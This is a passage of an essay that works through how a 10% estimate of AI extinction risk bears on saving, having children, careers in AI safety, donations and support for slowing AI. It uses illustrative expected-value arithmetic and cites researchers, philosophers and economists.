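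The argument has limits for someone as worried as Mowshowitz. At his 70% estimate, a person with log utility would cut their saving rate from 20% to 7%, so if he saves nearly as much as before, he must value peace of mind and flexibility highly. He also accepts that people with unusually good uses for money today may reach a different answer. Kirsch is more cautious. He told Business Insider that he understands why some researchers stop saving but wouldn't recommend it, because the future is so uncertain and people can still change it.

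Soares doesn't save, but he agrees with much of this attitude. He told the October podcast that people have always lived with plague and war, and that "you do what you can and then you live a good life". Mowshowitz allows for a few changes, such as doing bucket-list items sooner. For the worker on $60,000 who puts the risk at 10%, the cut in saving would free $980 a year to pay for them.

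## Having children

A worker who fears AI can save a little less each year, but having a child is a yes-or-no choice. It is also permanent, and it affects someone who doesn't exist yet. When the safety researcher Steven Adler left OpenAI, he wrote that thinking about where to raise a future family made him wonder whether humanity would get that far, according to VICE's *Another OpenAI Researcher Quit—and Said He’s ‘Pretty Terrified’*.

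By September 2026 the worry had spread well beyond AI companies. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder was walking home from her children's school when she read that AI could cause human extinction, and stopped in her tracks. Kinder runs an organisation that studies AI's effect on jobs, but Vesti.bg's *Майките срещу AI* reports that she reacted as a mother, and that she had never felt such fear of something outside her control.

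David Krueger, who puts the risk of extinction above 50%, has decided not to have children. Ημέρα lists the decision among the ways his fears have shaped his life, but doesn't give his reasoning. He might think it unfair to a child to be born now, not want to risk losing one, or want to keep his time for his work. A 10% risk affects each of these reasons differently.

In *Mourning a life without AI*, Nikola Jurkovic writes that he had hoped to raise a family in a world like today's and now probably won't get to. He thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years. A commenter, Nina, told him to say that he doesn't *want* to raise a family, because she thought he had a better than 90% chance of managing it if he tried. He answered that having a family means raising children to about 18, which extinction would literally prevent. They disagreed mostly about AI, since Nina put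 the chance of his family dying within 20 years far below 1%.

At a 10% risk over ten years, Nina is closer to the truth. Leaving other causes of death aside, a child born today would have a 90% chance of reaching age ten. If the yearly risk then stayed the same, the chance of reaching 18 would be 0.9^1.8, or 83%.

### Whether a short life is good for the child

In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise, a mother who is active in effective altruism, considers whether having children is fair to them. In the 1980s, a friend's parents asked their priest whether it was all right to have a child when there might be a nuclear war, and he said yes. Wise agrees. She thinks a reasonably happy person is better off with a short life than with none. She says most children seem to enjoy life from about age one, though she admits that the data on children's happiness are poor. Her older children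 told her they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

Early death harms a child by taking away years that they would otherwise have had. But a couple deciding whether to conceive can't give the child those years by deciding against it. As an illustration, let each good year count as 1 and a full life last 80 years. With a 10% chance of dying at ten, the child's life has an expected value of

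0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 10 = 73

If the child were certain to die at ten, the value would be 10. A higher risk of extinction lowers the value but never takes it below zero, so on Wise's view no p(doom) is high enough to make having a child wrong for the child's own sake.

Another commenter on Jurkovic's essay objected that it is unethical to create someone you know will die sooner than average, and that nobody sets out to have a child who will die of cancer at ten. One reply was that a child with cancer dies before their classmates, whereas in an extinction, all children born on the same day would die at the same age. The objection also assumes that the parents know their child will die early, but parents who put the risk at 10% expect their child to grow up.

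Many philosophers doubt that we have a reason to create a person just because their life would be good. Jan Narveson argued in the 1960s that morality requires us to make existing people happy, but not to create more happy people. Yet almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to conceive a child whose life would be nothing but agony. Jeff McMahan later named this pair of beliefs the Asymmetry. One defence of it is that someone who suffers can complain of having been born, while a child who was never conceived can't miss the happy life they would have had.

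Someone who accepts the Asymmetry can still approve of having a child at a 10% risk of extinction. The parents' wish for a child is a reason in favour, and a short, happy life isn't a reason against. A problem for the Asymmetry is that any life might turn out badly. If that chance counts against having a child, and the much larger chance of a good life doesn't count in favour, the child's interests always weigh against being born. David Benatar accepts a similar conclusion in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), which argues that coming into existence is always a harm. Other philosophers reply that the good parts of a life can offset the bad parts even if they give no reason to create it. Benatar's argument would rule out having children even without the 10% risk.

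Prolonged suffering is different, because it could make a life worse than no life. Wise assumes the worst case is death, not dystopia or torture. She says she hasn't thought those other outcomes through, and advises anyone undecided to think about them more. Several of Jurkovic's commenters feared a future in which AI keeps people alive in terrible conditions.

To extend the illustration, suppose that a year of extreme suffering counts as −10 and that the worst outcome is 80 such years. A child's prospects would then be bad overall if the chance of that outcome were above 9.1%, since

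(1 − s) × 80 = s × 800

gives s = 80/880. If each such year counts as −100, the break-even probability falls to about 1%. The weight is a moral judgement, and nobody has a well-founded estimate of s. An estimate of p(doom) doesn't provide one, because it combines extinction with losses of control that people might survive in comfort or in misery. One commenter would refuse a 99.99% chance of utopia if the alternative included any chance at all of a thousand years of torture. A rule that strict would forbid almost every choice, since few options bring such a chance to exactly zero.

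### The risk of losing a child

The United Nations estimates that about 93 of every 1,000 children born worldwide in 1990 died before the age of five. Within living memory, then, the average parent faced roughly a 10% risk of losing a newborn before that age. Nina points out that about half of all children once died before 15. She argues that if a 50% risk were a good enough reason not to have children, nobody should have had any until industrial times.

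Her point shows that people can live with such a risk, but not that they chose it freely. Most of those parents had no reliable contraception, and many needed children to work and to support them in old age. Parents in rich countries are also used to far less danger. An American child has roughly a 0.7% chance of dying before age ten, so an added 10% risk of extinction would raise that fifteenfold, to about 10.6%.

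The two risks also affect families differently. Suppose a couple in 1990 had five children, each with a 9.3% chance of dying young, and that the deaths were independent. The couple had a 39% chance of losing at least one child but only about a seven-in-a-million chance of losing all five. A 10% risk of extinction would give the same couple a 10% chance of losing all five together, and having more children would not reduce that chance.

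Parents who lose a child to illness may grieve for decades, but in a sudden extinction they would die at about the same time as the child. They would still lose everything they hoped to leave behind, including grandchildren and the community that would have remembered them. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people value depends on others living after them. Childless people would lose that future too. The risk of extinction weakens one of the reasons for having children, especially for people who want descendants more than they want to bring up a child. The hardest years of parenting also come first, so someone who expects the world to end in three years might expect more hardship than reward from having a child.

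Living with the fear of a catastrophe harms parents even if nothing happens. One of Jurkovic's commenters expected that having a baby would make them feel strongly protective and helpless. A contributor to *Is the AI timeline too short to have children?* answers a similar worry by saying that any child will most likely die one day, with or without AI, and that the contributor doesn't mourn a daughter who is alive and well.

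Wise has changed fairly little at home. Her children go to school as usual, since she saw during the pandemic that they wouldn't be happier without it. Like Mowshowitz, who advises frightened people to go on living normally, she doesn't want to leave her family unprepared for an ordinary future. She compares parents today to people training blacksmiths in 1750, when factories were coming but it was still too early to stop. She does try to live a little more as if life might be short. The family hugs more, got kittens, and takes trips that sometimes mean missing school.

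### Children and work on AI risk

Wise considers the effect on a parent's work separately from whether having a child is fair to the child. Some people feel entitled to make large personal decisions as they like, even if their work suffers. Others care more about the work than about a fulfilling private life. She respects both positions, but doubts that parenthood makes people, especially mothers, more productive. She also thinks it would be corrosive if people in the field came to treat childlessness as a sign of dedication.

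A researcher who cuts their week from 50 hours to 40 for ten years gives up two years' work. The loss is greatest while the children are small, which matters more to someone who expects the danger soon. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* reports that Krueger thinks people could lose control of advanced AI this year or next. Someone with his beliefs and his job faces a conflict between having a baby and doing the work. Most people with a 10% estimate don't do work that affects the risk, so they don't face this conflict.

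A contributor to *Would you have a baby in 2024?* thinks it is wrong to base decisions about personal happiness on one's impact on the world. They also reject the opposite argument, that people should have children who might grow up to help, because teaching interested students would be a safer and more effective way to get helpers. Someone who wants a child but decides not to have one might also become unhappy enough to do worse work, so the hours saved overstate the gain.

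### Waiting for better information

In June 2023 Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google's research arm, Google X, advised people without children to put off having any because AI was advancing so fast (Das, 2023, *Hold off from having kids because of AI*). A woman who followed this advice at 35 is now 38.

Waiting gives people time to learn more about AI, but it also lowers their chance of having a child. In 2004, the demographer Henri Leridon estimated this decline with a computer model of natural conception. He counted only conceptions that led to a live birth.

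| Woman's age when the couple starts trying | Conceives within one year | Conceives within four years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 91% |
| 35 | 66% | 84% |
| 40 | 44% | 64% |

Fertility treatment makes up for only some of the births lost by waiting. In Leridon's model, it made up for about half of those lost by waiting from age 30 to 35, and less than 30% of those lost by waiting from 35 to 40. Habbema and colleagues calculated in 2015 that, for a 90% chance of success without IVF, a couple needs to start trying by the time the woman is 32 to have one child, and by 27 to have two.

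Suppose that a couple would like a child, but that news over the next five years might make them wish they hadn't had one. Let q be the chance of such news. Assume that a child they are glad to have is worth 1 to them, and a child they regret having is worth −1. If the woman is 35, trying now and waiting until she is 40 are equally good when

0.84 × (1 − 2q) = 0.64 × (1 − q)

This gives q = 19%, so they should wait only if they think they are more than 19% likely to change their minds. For a 30-year-old woman considering waiting until 35, the same calculation gives 7%, because her fertility would fall less during the wait.

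A couple who put p(doom) at 10% can work out roughly how large q could be. Suppose they would regret having a child only if their estimate rose to 50%. Their possible future estimates must average 10%, so the chance of reaching 50% is at most 20%, and it is that high only if the estimate otherwise falls to zero. If it would otherwise fall to 5%, the chance is about 11%, which is enough to justify waiting at age 30 but not at 35.

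The example leaves out some drawbacks of waiting. If a catastrophe came in 2036, a child born in 2027 would have lived nine years, and a child born in 2032 only four. Parents who share Wise's view that a short, happy life is worth having might not regret having a child even if the risk were 50%. If so, the risk from AI is no reason for them to wait.

Some people hope to avoid the trade-off by waiting. One of Jurkovic's commenters looked forward to becoming a parent after superintelligence arrives, expecting that a child would then be safe and healthy. This would work only if AI goes well and either arrives while the commenter can still have children or brings medicine that restores fertility. Freezing eggs is a less speculative way to keep the option open, but it doesn't guarantee a birth, and it works better when done at a younger age.

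### Climate worry and births

Concern about climate change offers some evidence on whether people who fear for the future have fewer children. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 39% said climate change made them hesitant to have children, though hesitation at that age may not last. In 2023 the Pew Research Center asked childless Americans under 50 why they were unlikely to have children, and 26% named the environment as a major reason, while 57% said they just didn't want to.

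In a 2023 review by Dillarstone and colleagues, 12 of 13 studies linked stronger climate concerns to less favourable attitudes towards having children. Lockwood, Powdthavee and Oswald looked at actual births. They followed thousands of people in Britain over several years and found that those committed to a green lifestyle were less likely to go on to have a child, even after allowing for differences such as age, education and marital status. But they measured how people lived rather than how frightened they were, and people with green lifestyles may want fewer children for other reasons. Fear probably prevents some births, but we can't tell how many from these studies.

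Worry can also influence the decision without settling it. Vesti.bg describes a writer near Philadelphia who thought hard about climate change before having her son. Her late mother had written, while making the same choice, that life is worth repeating, and that line helped the writer decide. Her son is now three and a half, and she describes her fear of AI as a constant quiet noise at the back of her mind.

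The same article cites a finding that 64% of Americans think AI is at least somewhat likely to become powerful enough to seriously threaten humanity's survival. If the warnings of September 2026 led any of them to put off having a child, the effect won't appear in birth figures before mid-2027. It will also be hard to separate from the effects of housing costs, jobs and other factors.

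## Changing work or giving money to reduce the risk

Unlike savers and would-be parents, people who change jobs or give money away hope to reduce the risk from AI, so the size of the risk matters less to them than how much their work or money could reduce it. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and sees a cheap way to halve it has a strong reason to work on it, while someone who puts it at 90% and thinks nobody can do anything about it has none.

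### One person's share

Suppose, as an illustration, that 10,000 people working on AI safety together cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. On average, each of them cuts it by

0.01 / 10,000 = 0.000001

or one in a million. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, so each worker makes their own life safer by one micromort. When the US Department of Transportation decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost, it values preventing one death at $13.7 million in 2024 dollars. At that rate, one micromort is worth about $14.

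A gain in personal safety worth $14 is not a good reason to change careers. A safety job that pays $50,000 a year less than the alternative costs the worker $500,000 over ten years. To make up for that through personal safety alone, the worker would have to cut the risk single-handedly by 3.6 percentage points, more than a third of the 10%. Counting a partner and two children raises the benefit only to about $55.

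But everyone else alive gets the same one-in-a-million benefit. Across 8.2 billion people, that adds up to 8,200 lives saved in expectation, so the $500,000 pay cut comes to about $61 per life. The case for such work therefore rests almost entirely on concern for other people. Someone afraid for themselves and their family has good reason to want others to do this work, but hardly any selfish reason to do it.

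The 8,200 figure is an average over three outcomes. In 90 cases out of 100, humanity would have survived without the 10,000 workers, in nine it dies out despite their work, and in one their work saves everyone. The figure also assumes that the catastrophe is extinction. If part of the one-percentage-point reduction comes from preventing a takeover that would have left people alive, the workers save fewer lives.

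### What a donation buys

The same method works for money. Suppose $100 million spent on AI safety cuts the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. That would save 820,000 lives in expectation, at $122 each. GiveWell, which researches charities, estimates that its top charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500, mostly by protecting young children from malaria and other diseases. At $5,000, saving a life through these charities costs 41 times as much as through the AI safety work.

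A donor could therefore overestimate the reduction in AI risk by a factor of 41 before giving to malaria prevention would save as many lives. At that point, the $100 million would cut the risk by 0.00024 percentage points. The factor falls to 28 when comparing years of life instead of lives, if the average person alive has about 45 years left and a child who survives malaria has about 65.

A factor of 41 would be a large margin for most charities, but it is small here because the 0.01 points is only an assumption. GiveWell can draw on randomised trials that compared villages with and without bed nets, and nobody can run such a trial on extinction. If a donor thinks there is a 5% chance that the money works as well as assumed and a 95% chance that it does nothing, the expected cost is $2,440 a life, still lower than for bed nets. If the donor also sees a 3% chance that the money *raises* the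 risk by 0.01 points, the net benefit falls to 2% of the original figure, and the cost rises to $6,100 a life.

The size of the risk matters here too, because people can't remove more risk than there is. A cut of 0.01 percentage points is a thousandth of a 10% risk. The table assumes that $100 million removes a thousandth of the risk, however large the risk is.

| Chance of extinction from AI | Cut for $100 million | Cost per expected life |
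|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 points | $122 |
| 3%, the 2022 tournament's AI experts | 0.003 points | $407 |
| 0.38%, the tournament's superforecasters | 0.00038 points | $3,200 |
| 0.00002%, Thorstad's total for Carlsmith's steps, treated as extinction | 0.00000002 points | $61 million |

A donor can share the superforecasters' low estimate and still prefer AI safety to bed nets, though only just. Thorstad's estimate rules it out.

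### The next person and the next dollar

Both examples use averages, but someone choosing a career needs to know what one more person would add. The first people in a field usually take the most useful jobs. If the reduction in risk grows with the square root of the number of workers, the 10,001st worker adds half the average, or about 4,100 expected lives. Someone with a skill the field is short of might add more than the average.

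In *It's still up to us in 2027*, an appeal published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in November 2026, Rodriguez writes that most work on AI safety is badly understaffed and that "serious money" is waiting for good projects. If she is right, an extra worker is worth more than the average worker and an extra dollar is worth less than the average dollar, so a donor should doubt the $122 figure more than a job-seeker doubts the 8,200. However, Rodriguez was recruiting, and she discloses that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is a major funder of 80,000 Hours and also funds some of the groups she recommends.

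Someone who takes a safety job may also displace another applicant. If that applicant would have done the job 90% as well, the person hired adds only a tenth of their apparent contribution, or 820 lives in the example. The person hired adds more if the displaced applicant takes a different safety job instead of leaving the field.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, whose estimate is in the table's last row, argues in his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks* that published estimates of existential risk are often far too high and that the arguments behind them are thin. He says people who make such extraordinary claims should give better evidence.

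A donor who finds Thorstad persuasive may still not be certain he is right. If they give his figure 95% of the weight and a 10% risk the other 5%, their average estimate is 0.5%, and AI safety again costs $2,440 per expected life saved. If the money removes a thousandth of the risk, whatever its size, they would have to be almost 98% confident in Thorstad's figure before bed nets saved more expected lives per dollar.

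That reply is weaker than it looks because doubts about the size of the risk and about the work multiply. If a donor gives the 10% risk a 5% weight, and separately sees only a 5% chance that the money works as assumed, the combined chance is 0.25%. That raises the cost from $122 to $48,800 a life, almost ten times as much as bed nets. With either doubt alone, AI safety would still cost less per life than bed nets, so someone who quotes the $122 should have an answer to both.

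Thorstad also objects to calculations that count future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if the Earth could support 10^16 future lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad replies that people who think the risk is high can't easily claim such benefits, because on their view humanity would probably die out soon afterwards anyway.

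A simple version of his model gives every century that humanity survives a value of 1, and every century the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is

(1 − r) / r

If the risk is 1% every century, humanity's expected future is 99 centuries, and if it is 20%, only four. Removing this century's risk adds exactly one century to either figure, because at 20% it raises the chance of having a future by more than at 1%, but that future is shorter.

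The usual reply is that the risk will fall if people learn to control superintelligence. Suppose the risk is 10% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Humanity could then expect about 1,000 more centuries if it survives this one, so removing the 10% risk would add about 100 centuries on average. Thorstad doubts that anyone has good reason to expect such a large and lasting fall. The reply is more plausible for AI than for most dangers, since a controlled superintelligence might help people manage other risks, but it adds another uncertain step to the argument.

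The comparison with bed nets doesn't depend on this dispute, because it counts only people alive now. A child whom a bed net saves will face the same risk from AI as everyone else. Donors can therefore defend giving to AI safety without citing 10^16 future lives, which is a much more disputed argument.

### Whether to act on one chance in a million

Some people accept all the arithmetic and still feel that a one-in-a-million chance is too small to build a career on. Philosophers discuss an extreme form of this worry under Yudkowsky's name for it, Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him many times over. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false. The mugger keeps raising the sum until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, even at the tiny probability Pascal gives the promise. Philosophers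 use the term fanaticism for the view that a large enough prize can make up for any nonzero chance, however small.

One simple defence is to ignore very small chances. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating anything below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy man of 56 had roughly that chance of dying within the next day and didn't worry about it. Bradley Monton, a philosopher who defended a similar rule in 2019, set his limit at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance would therefore be ignored under Buffon's rule but not under Monton's.

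Buffon's rule gives odd results when many people work together. Between them, the 10,000 safety workers have a 1 in 100 chance of saving everyone, which Buffon would take seriously. But if each of them ignores their own share, nobody does the work and everyone loses that chance. A driver who followed the rule would also not bother with a seat belt on any single trip.

Fanaticism is hard to avoid completely, though. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a long series of gambles, each slightly less likely to win than the one before but with a vastly larger prize. If each step is an improvement, the last gamble, which will almost certainly win nothing, is better than the sure and generous reward at the start. To reject that conclusion, a person must either refuse at some step to accept a slightly lower chance of winning, however large the prize, or deny that a series of improvements leads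 to something better. Both positions are uncomfortable, and so is accepting the last gamble.

The worker's choice is much less extreme than Pascal's mugging. The mugger can promise any amount, but the worker can save at most the 8.2 billion people alive today, and a one-in-a-million chance is within the range of ordinary risks. A calculation that counts 10^16 future lives is closer to the Pascal's wager that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about.

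Voters act on even smaller chances. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If it is reasonable to vote for the sake of others at those odds, a one in a million chance isn't in itself too small to act on. But a career takes years rather than the hour needed to vote. Safety work might also accidentally increase the risk, whereas a vote counts for the candidate the voter chose.

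People may also want to be fairly sure that they have done some good. Someone who gives $5,000 a year to GiveWell's charities for forty years will probably save about forty children, while the safety worker will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. A person can prefer giving without having miscalculated, but they are then putting their wish to make a difference ahead of the expected number of lives saved.

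### Jobs that might raise the risk

The chance of doing harm is greatest at the companies that build the most advanced AI. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, heavily revised in 2024) recommends some jobs there in safety research, information security and company policy. It advises people to avoid most other jobs, from building larger models to sales and fundraising, unless they strongly trust the company's leaders, because those jobs mainly help the company move faster.

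Even safety research can both lower and raise the risk. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make models easier to control. It also made them more useful, which attracted customers and investment. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still lowers the risk overall, but says people disagree sharply about which research does.

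Someone might take a job building more capable models to learn skills for safety work later. One adviser whom 80,000 Hours quotes defends this by pointing out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more person adds only 1/6,000 to the effort. But anyone who counts benefits as small as one in a million also has to count harms of that size. If 6,000 people were together responsible for a 10% risk of extinction, each would on average account for 17 in a million, or about 137,000 expected deaths, which is seventeen times the benefit from the safety worker in the first example. This figure is too high for the many authors who did nothing to advance the most powerful systems.

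80,000 Hours considers it a weak excuse to say that someone else would do a harmful job anyway. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and high salaries suggest that AI companies are short of talent. The argument also applies to good jobs, so a person can't use it to dismiss the harm they do in one job and still claim full credit for the good they do in another.

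### Coxon leaves and Cerón Uribe stays

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation prompted Hubinger's public estimate, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares. He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he had at first planned only to leave, and that he told interviewers, "I thought I can't be part of this anymore".

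By November he was less sure. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* describes a conversation at Stanford University in which he said that he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he might go back. He was comparing leaving with a safety job he didn't have, since he worked on pretraining. 80,000 Hours thinks larger models and more data speed up AI most, so if he shares its view, he had a good reason to stop doing pretraining. It is harder to say whether he should have moved to a safety team instead of leaving.

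Coxon's resignation also had an effect that few others could repeat. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, and it may have led some readers to take the risk seriously for the first time. The tenth researcher to resign with the same warning will probably get much less attention, so the impact of his resignation is a poor guide for colleagues thinking of following him.

Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, which he calls "blood money". He told the Stanford audience that he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything. His other reason for keeping the money was that he likes it. On the earlier assumption, donating $100,000 to AI safety would cut the risk by one in ten million, so he is right that it would almost certainly not change the outcome. But the same $100,000 would save about 20 lives through GiveWell's charities, so his doubts about AI donations are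 no reason to keep the money.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe is also alarmed, but in September 2026 he was still working at OpenAI as an alignment research engineer. In one of Palisade's video interviews, he said that the leading companies are racing "kind of blindfolded", and that nobody knows whether the result will be a cure for cancer, the loss of every job or everyone's death (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Coxon's concern about taking part in the race doesn't apply to him in the same way, because his job is to make the systems do what people intend.

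The case for staying in such a job is that safety researchers inside a company can work with its newest models, more computing power and its decision-makers, and can also object to what it does. Wiblin says in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that pressure from staff and outsiders has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved, partly because companies fear losing the people they need. Coxon similarly claimed at Stanford that the companies talk about slowing down only to prevent a mass exodus of staff. If so, employees have power because they might leave, though each can use that threat only once.

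Other insiders found they had little influence. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI's policy research team in 2024, told Palisade that it had become harder to shape the technology's direction. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left in 2026 after more than three years. He thought he should have stayed and fought for fundamental change, but the company was moving so fast that this seemed nearly impossible (Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*).

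The disagreement partly depends on what employees do when something goes wrong. A commenter in *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked*, a 2024 forum discussion, argued that only employees can act as whistleblowers. A critic of safety work at the companies called this the crux, and said such work might do good overall if some staff had the courage to expose dangerous practices. By that test, a researcher who stays should know in advance what would make them speak out or resign. 80,000 Hours similarly advises people at AI companies to keep friends and savings outside the company so that they are able to leave.

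### Advice for people outside the companies

80,000 Hours has become much more insistent since 2024. Rodriguez asks people who could work on AI safety to make a plan within a week and apply for several jobs before Christmas 2026, even if they already do other important work, such as saving children's lives. She cites Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, who advises most people to try to influence AI companies, work on policies that can take effect quickly, or do safety research that will be useful soon. In October, 80,000 Hours (2026) told AI company staff to check whether their current project was still their best chance to delay self-improving AI or make it less dangerous, and to move at once if it wasn't.

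The hurry comes from Rodriguez's belief that only a year may be left. If switching careers takes three months, nine months of useful work remain, and waiting one month loses a ninth of that time. Someone who expects the danger to be spread over ten years would have 117 useful months, and a month's delay would lose less than 1% of that time. Two people who both put the risk at 10% can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to apply this week or finish a project first.

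Many AI safety jobs don't require technical training. *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career*, published by 80,000 Hours, is by someone who used to write and edit, mostly about religion and medieval history. She lists openings for people who can run an office, organise events, explain AI safety to the public or work with government. Critics think 80,000 Hours should be more careful about which jobs it promotes. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* complains that its job board has listed commercial posts at AI companies, such as prompt engineer and IT support, without warning readers that the work might do harm.

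Rodriguez admits that applicants may hear nothing back, and that many people drop out once they see how much work a switch takes. If one in ten of those who try gets a suitable job, the expected benefit of trying is a tenth of the job's benefit, or 820 lives in the first example. Most of those who fail will lose some evenings and weekends. Her suggestion to begin with one application, one conversation or one evening of reading suits someone unsure about the 10%, much as joining an advisory panel suited Gowers. Resigning first is much riskier, especially for a young academic, who may find it hard to return.

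Someone who stays in an ordinary job can still give money. A person who earns $60,000 and donates a tenth would save 49 expected lives a year by funding work on AI risk at $122 per life, or about one a year through GiveWell's charities. In these examples, it would take $1 million in donations to match one average safety career, which is more than most people can give, though some who work at AI companies could. Anyone torn between the two causes can split the money, but a donor who cares only about expected lives would give all of it to whichever they think saves more per dollar.

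## Supporting faster or slower AI development

Most people will never work on AI safety or fund it, but they can vote, sign open letters and campaign for AI development to speed up or slow down. The best-known argument for slowing down compares AI to an aeroplane. In March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers of the New York Times whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. The figures came from the 2022 AI Impacts survey.

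People refuse to fly at much lower risks. In 2019, regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide after two crashes in five months, though the risk on any one flight was far below 10%. Disagreement among the engineers wouldn't reassure passengers much either, because if half of them put the risk at 10% and the other half at zero, the average estimate would still be 5%.

Comparing AI risk to a passenger's risk understates the problem of consent, because a passenger who dislikes the odds can stay at home, but nobody can opt out of an AI system that might kill everyone. Someone willing to take a 10% risk still has to explain why a company may take it on behalf of their neighbours' children. A ban on developing such systems also binds people who haven't agreed to it, such as a dying patient who would accept the risk for a chance of a cure.

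The comparison is weakest in how it treats benefits. A passenger who stays home loses only a trip, but everyone who goes without advanced AI will eventually die, and some might have lived longer with it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore prefers to compare AI to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. The surgery comparison fits an 80-year-old better than a 30-year-old, and it leaves out that a failed operation kills only the patient, while AI could kill everyone.

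Even if developing advanced AI is worth a 10% existential risk, it makes no sense to take that risk now if a short delay would let researchers eliminate it. The case for a slowdown depends on how long the delay would be and how much it would reduce the risk.

### Counting only one's own years

Suppose someone has 40 years left and cares only about how many years they can expect to live. Launching a powerful AI system has a 10% chance of killing everyone immediately. If it goes well, it adds x years to their life. They should want the launch if

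0.9 × (40 + x) > 40

which means that x must be more than 4.4 years. A 30-year-old with 50 years left would need 5.6 extra years, and an 80-year-old with nine years left would need only one.

The extra years are an average over all the futures in which AI goes well. If only a quarter of those futures bring longer lives, AI would have to add an average of about 18 years in that quarter.

Most people don't value their lives this way. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining years on heads and kills them on tails, even with $10,000 added. Self-interest is also an odd basis for voting, since a vote mostly affects other people.

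### Jones's trade-off between growth and survival

AI could also make people richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction society should accept in return for faster economic growth.

Jones estimates that the average American spends about $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six years' spending. Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, but each year of use brings a 1% risk of extinction. The expected cost of another year of AI is 1% of six years' spending, or 6% of one year's spending. The gain is 10%, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected cost is 12%, and society should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

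As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from extra money. How soon society should stop using the AI depends on how fast extra money loses its value. With a 1% annual risk of extinction and log utility, which means that doubling people's spending makes an extra dollar worth half as much, society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If doubling spending makes an extra dollar worth only a quarter as much, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

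Jones also considers an AI system whose risk all comes at the moment people start using it. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, the economy grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. In the columns for longer lives, AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy.

| Value of an extra dollar when spending doubles | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and longer lives |
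|---|---|---|---|---|
| About half (log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| A quarter | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| An eighth | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the middle row, even unlimited wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk. Under that row's assumption, the average American already has six-sevenths of the satisfaction that unlimited money could bring, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the rest.

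Longer lives raise the limits so much because people value extra years without the diminishing returns they get from extra money. By Jones's formula, with 10% growth, a 10% risk becomes acceptable in the middle row if AI also cuts death rates by about 11%, and in the bottom row if it cuts them by about 16%. So someone who thinks growth justifies a 10% risk must either have roughly log utility over money or expect AI to improve medicine as well.

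Other economists set a much lower limit. Pethokoukis (2025), in *The economics of AI apocalypse*, describes a model by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner in which people with a realistic aversion to risk should accept a risk of extinction only if it is below one in 100,000. Pethokoukis objects that this result depends on unprovable assumptions and that the model leaves out other dangers, such as pandemics, that AI might help prevent. His first objection also applies to Jones's model, and Jones says he isn't trying to settle whether to shut AI down.

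Pethokoukis also reports a later estimate by Jones that governments should spend at least 1% of economic output each year on making AI safer. A voter could support both fast development and far more spending on safety without contradiction.

### Bostrom's case for launching soon

Bostrom relies almost entirely on longer lives. He counts only people alive now and assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. They could then expect to live another 1,400 years, compared with 40 years without it. Launching superintelligence immediately would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below

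1 − 40/1,400 = 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation treats the choice as now or never. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let p be the risk today and r the rate at which it falls. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The wait that gives people the most expected years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

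or zero if this is negative. The table applies his formula to three starting risks.

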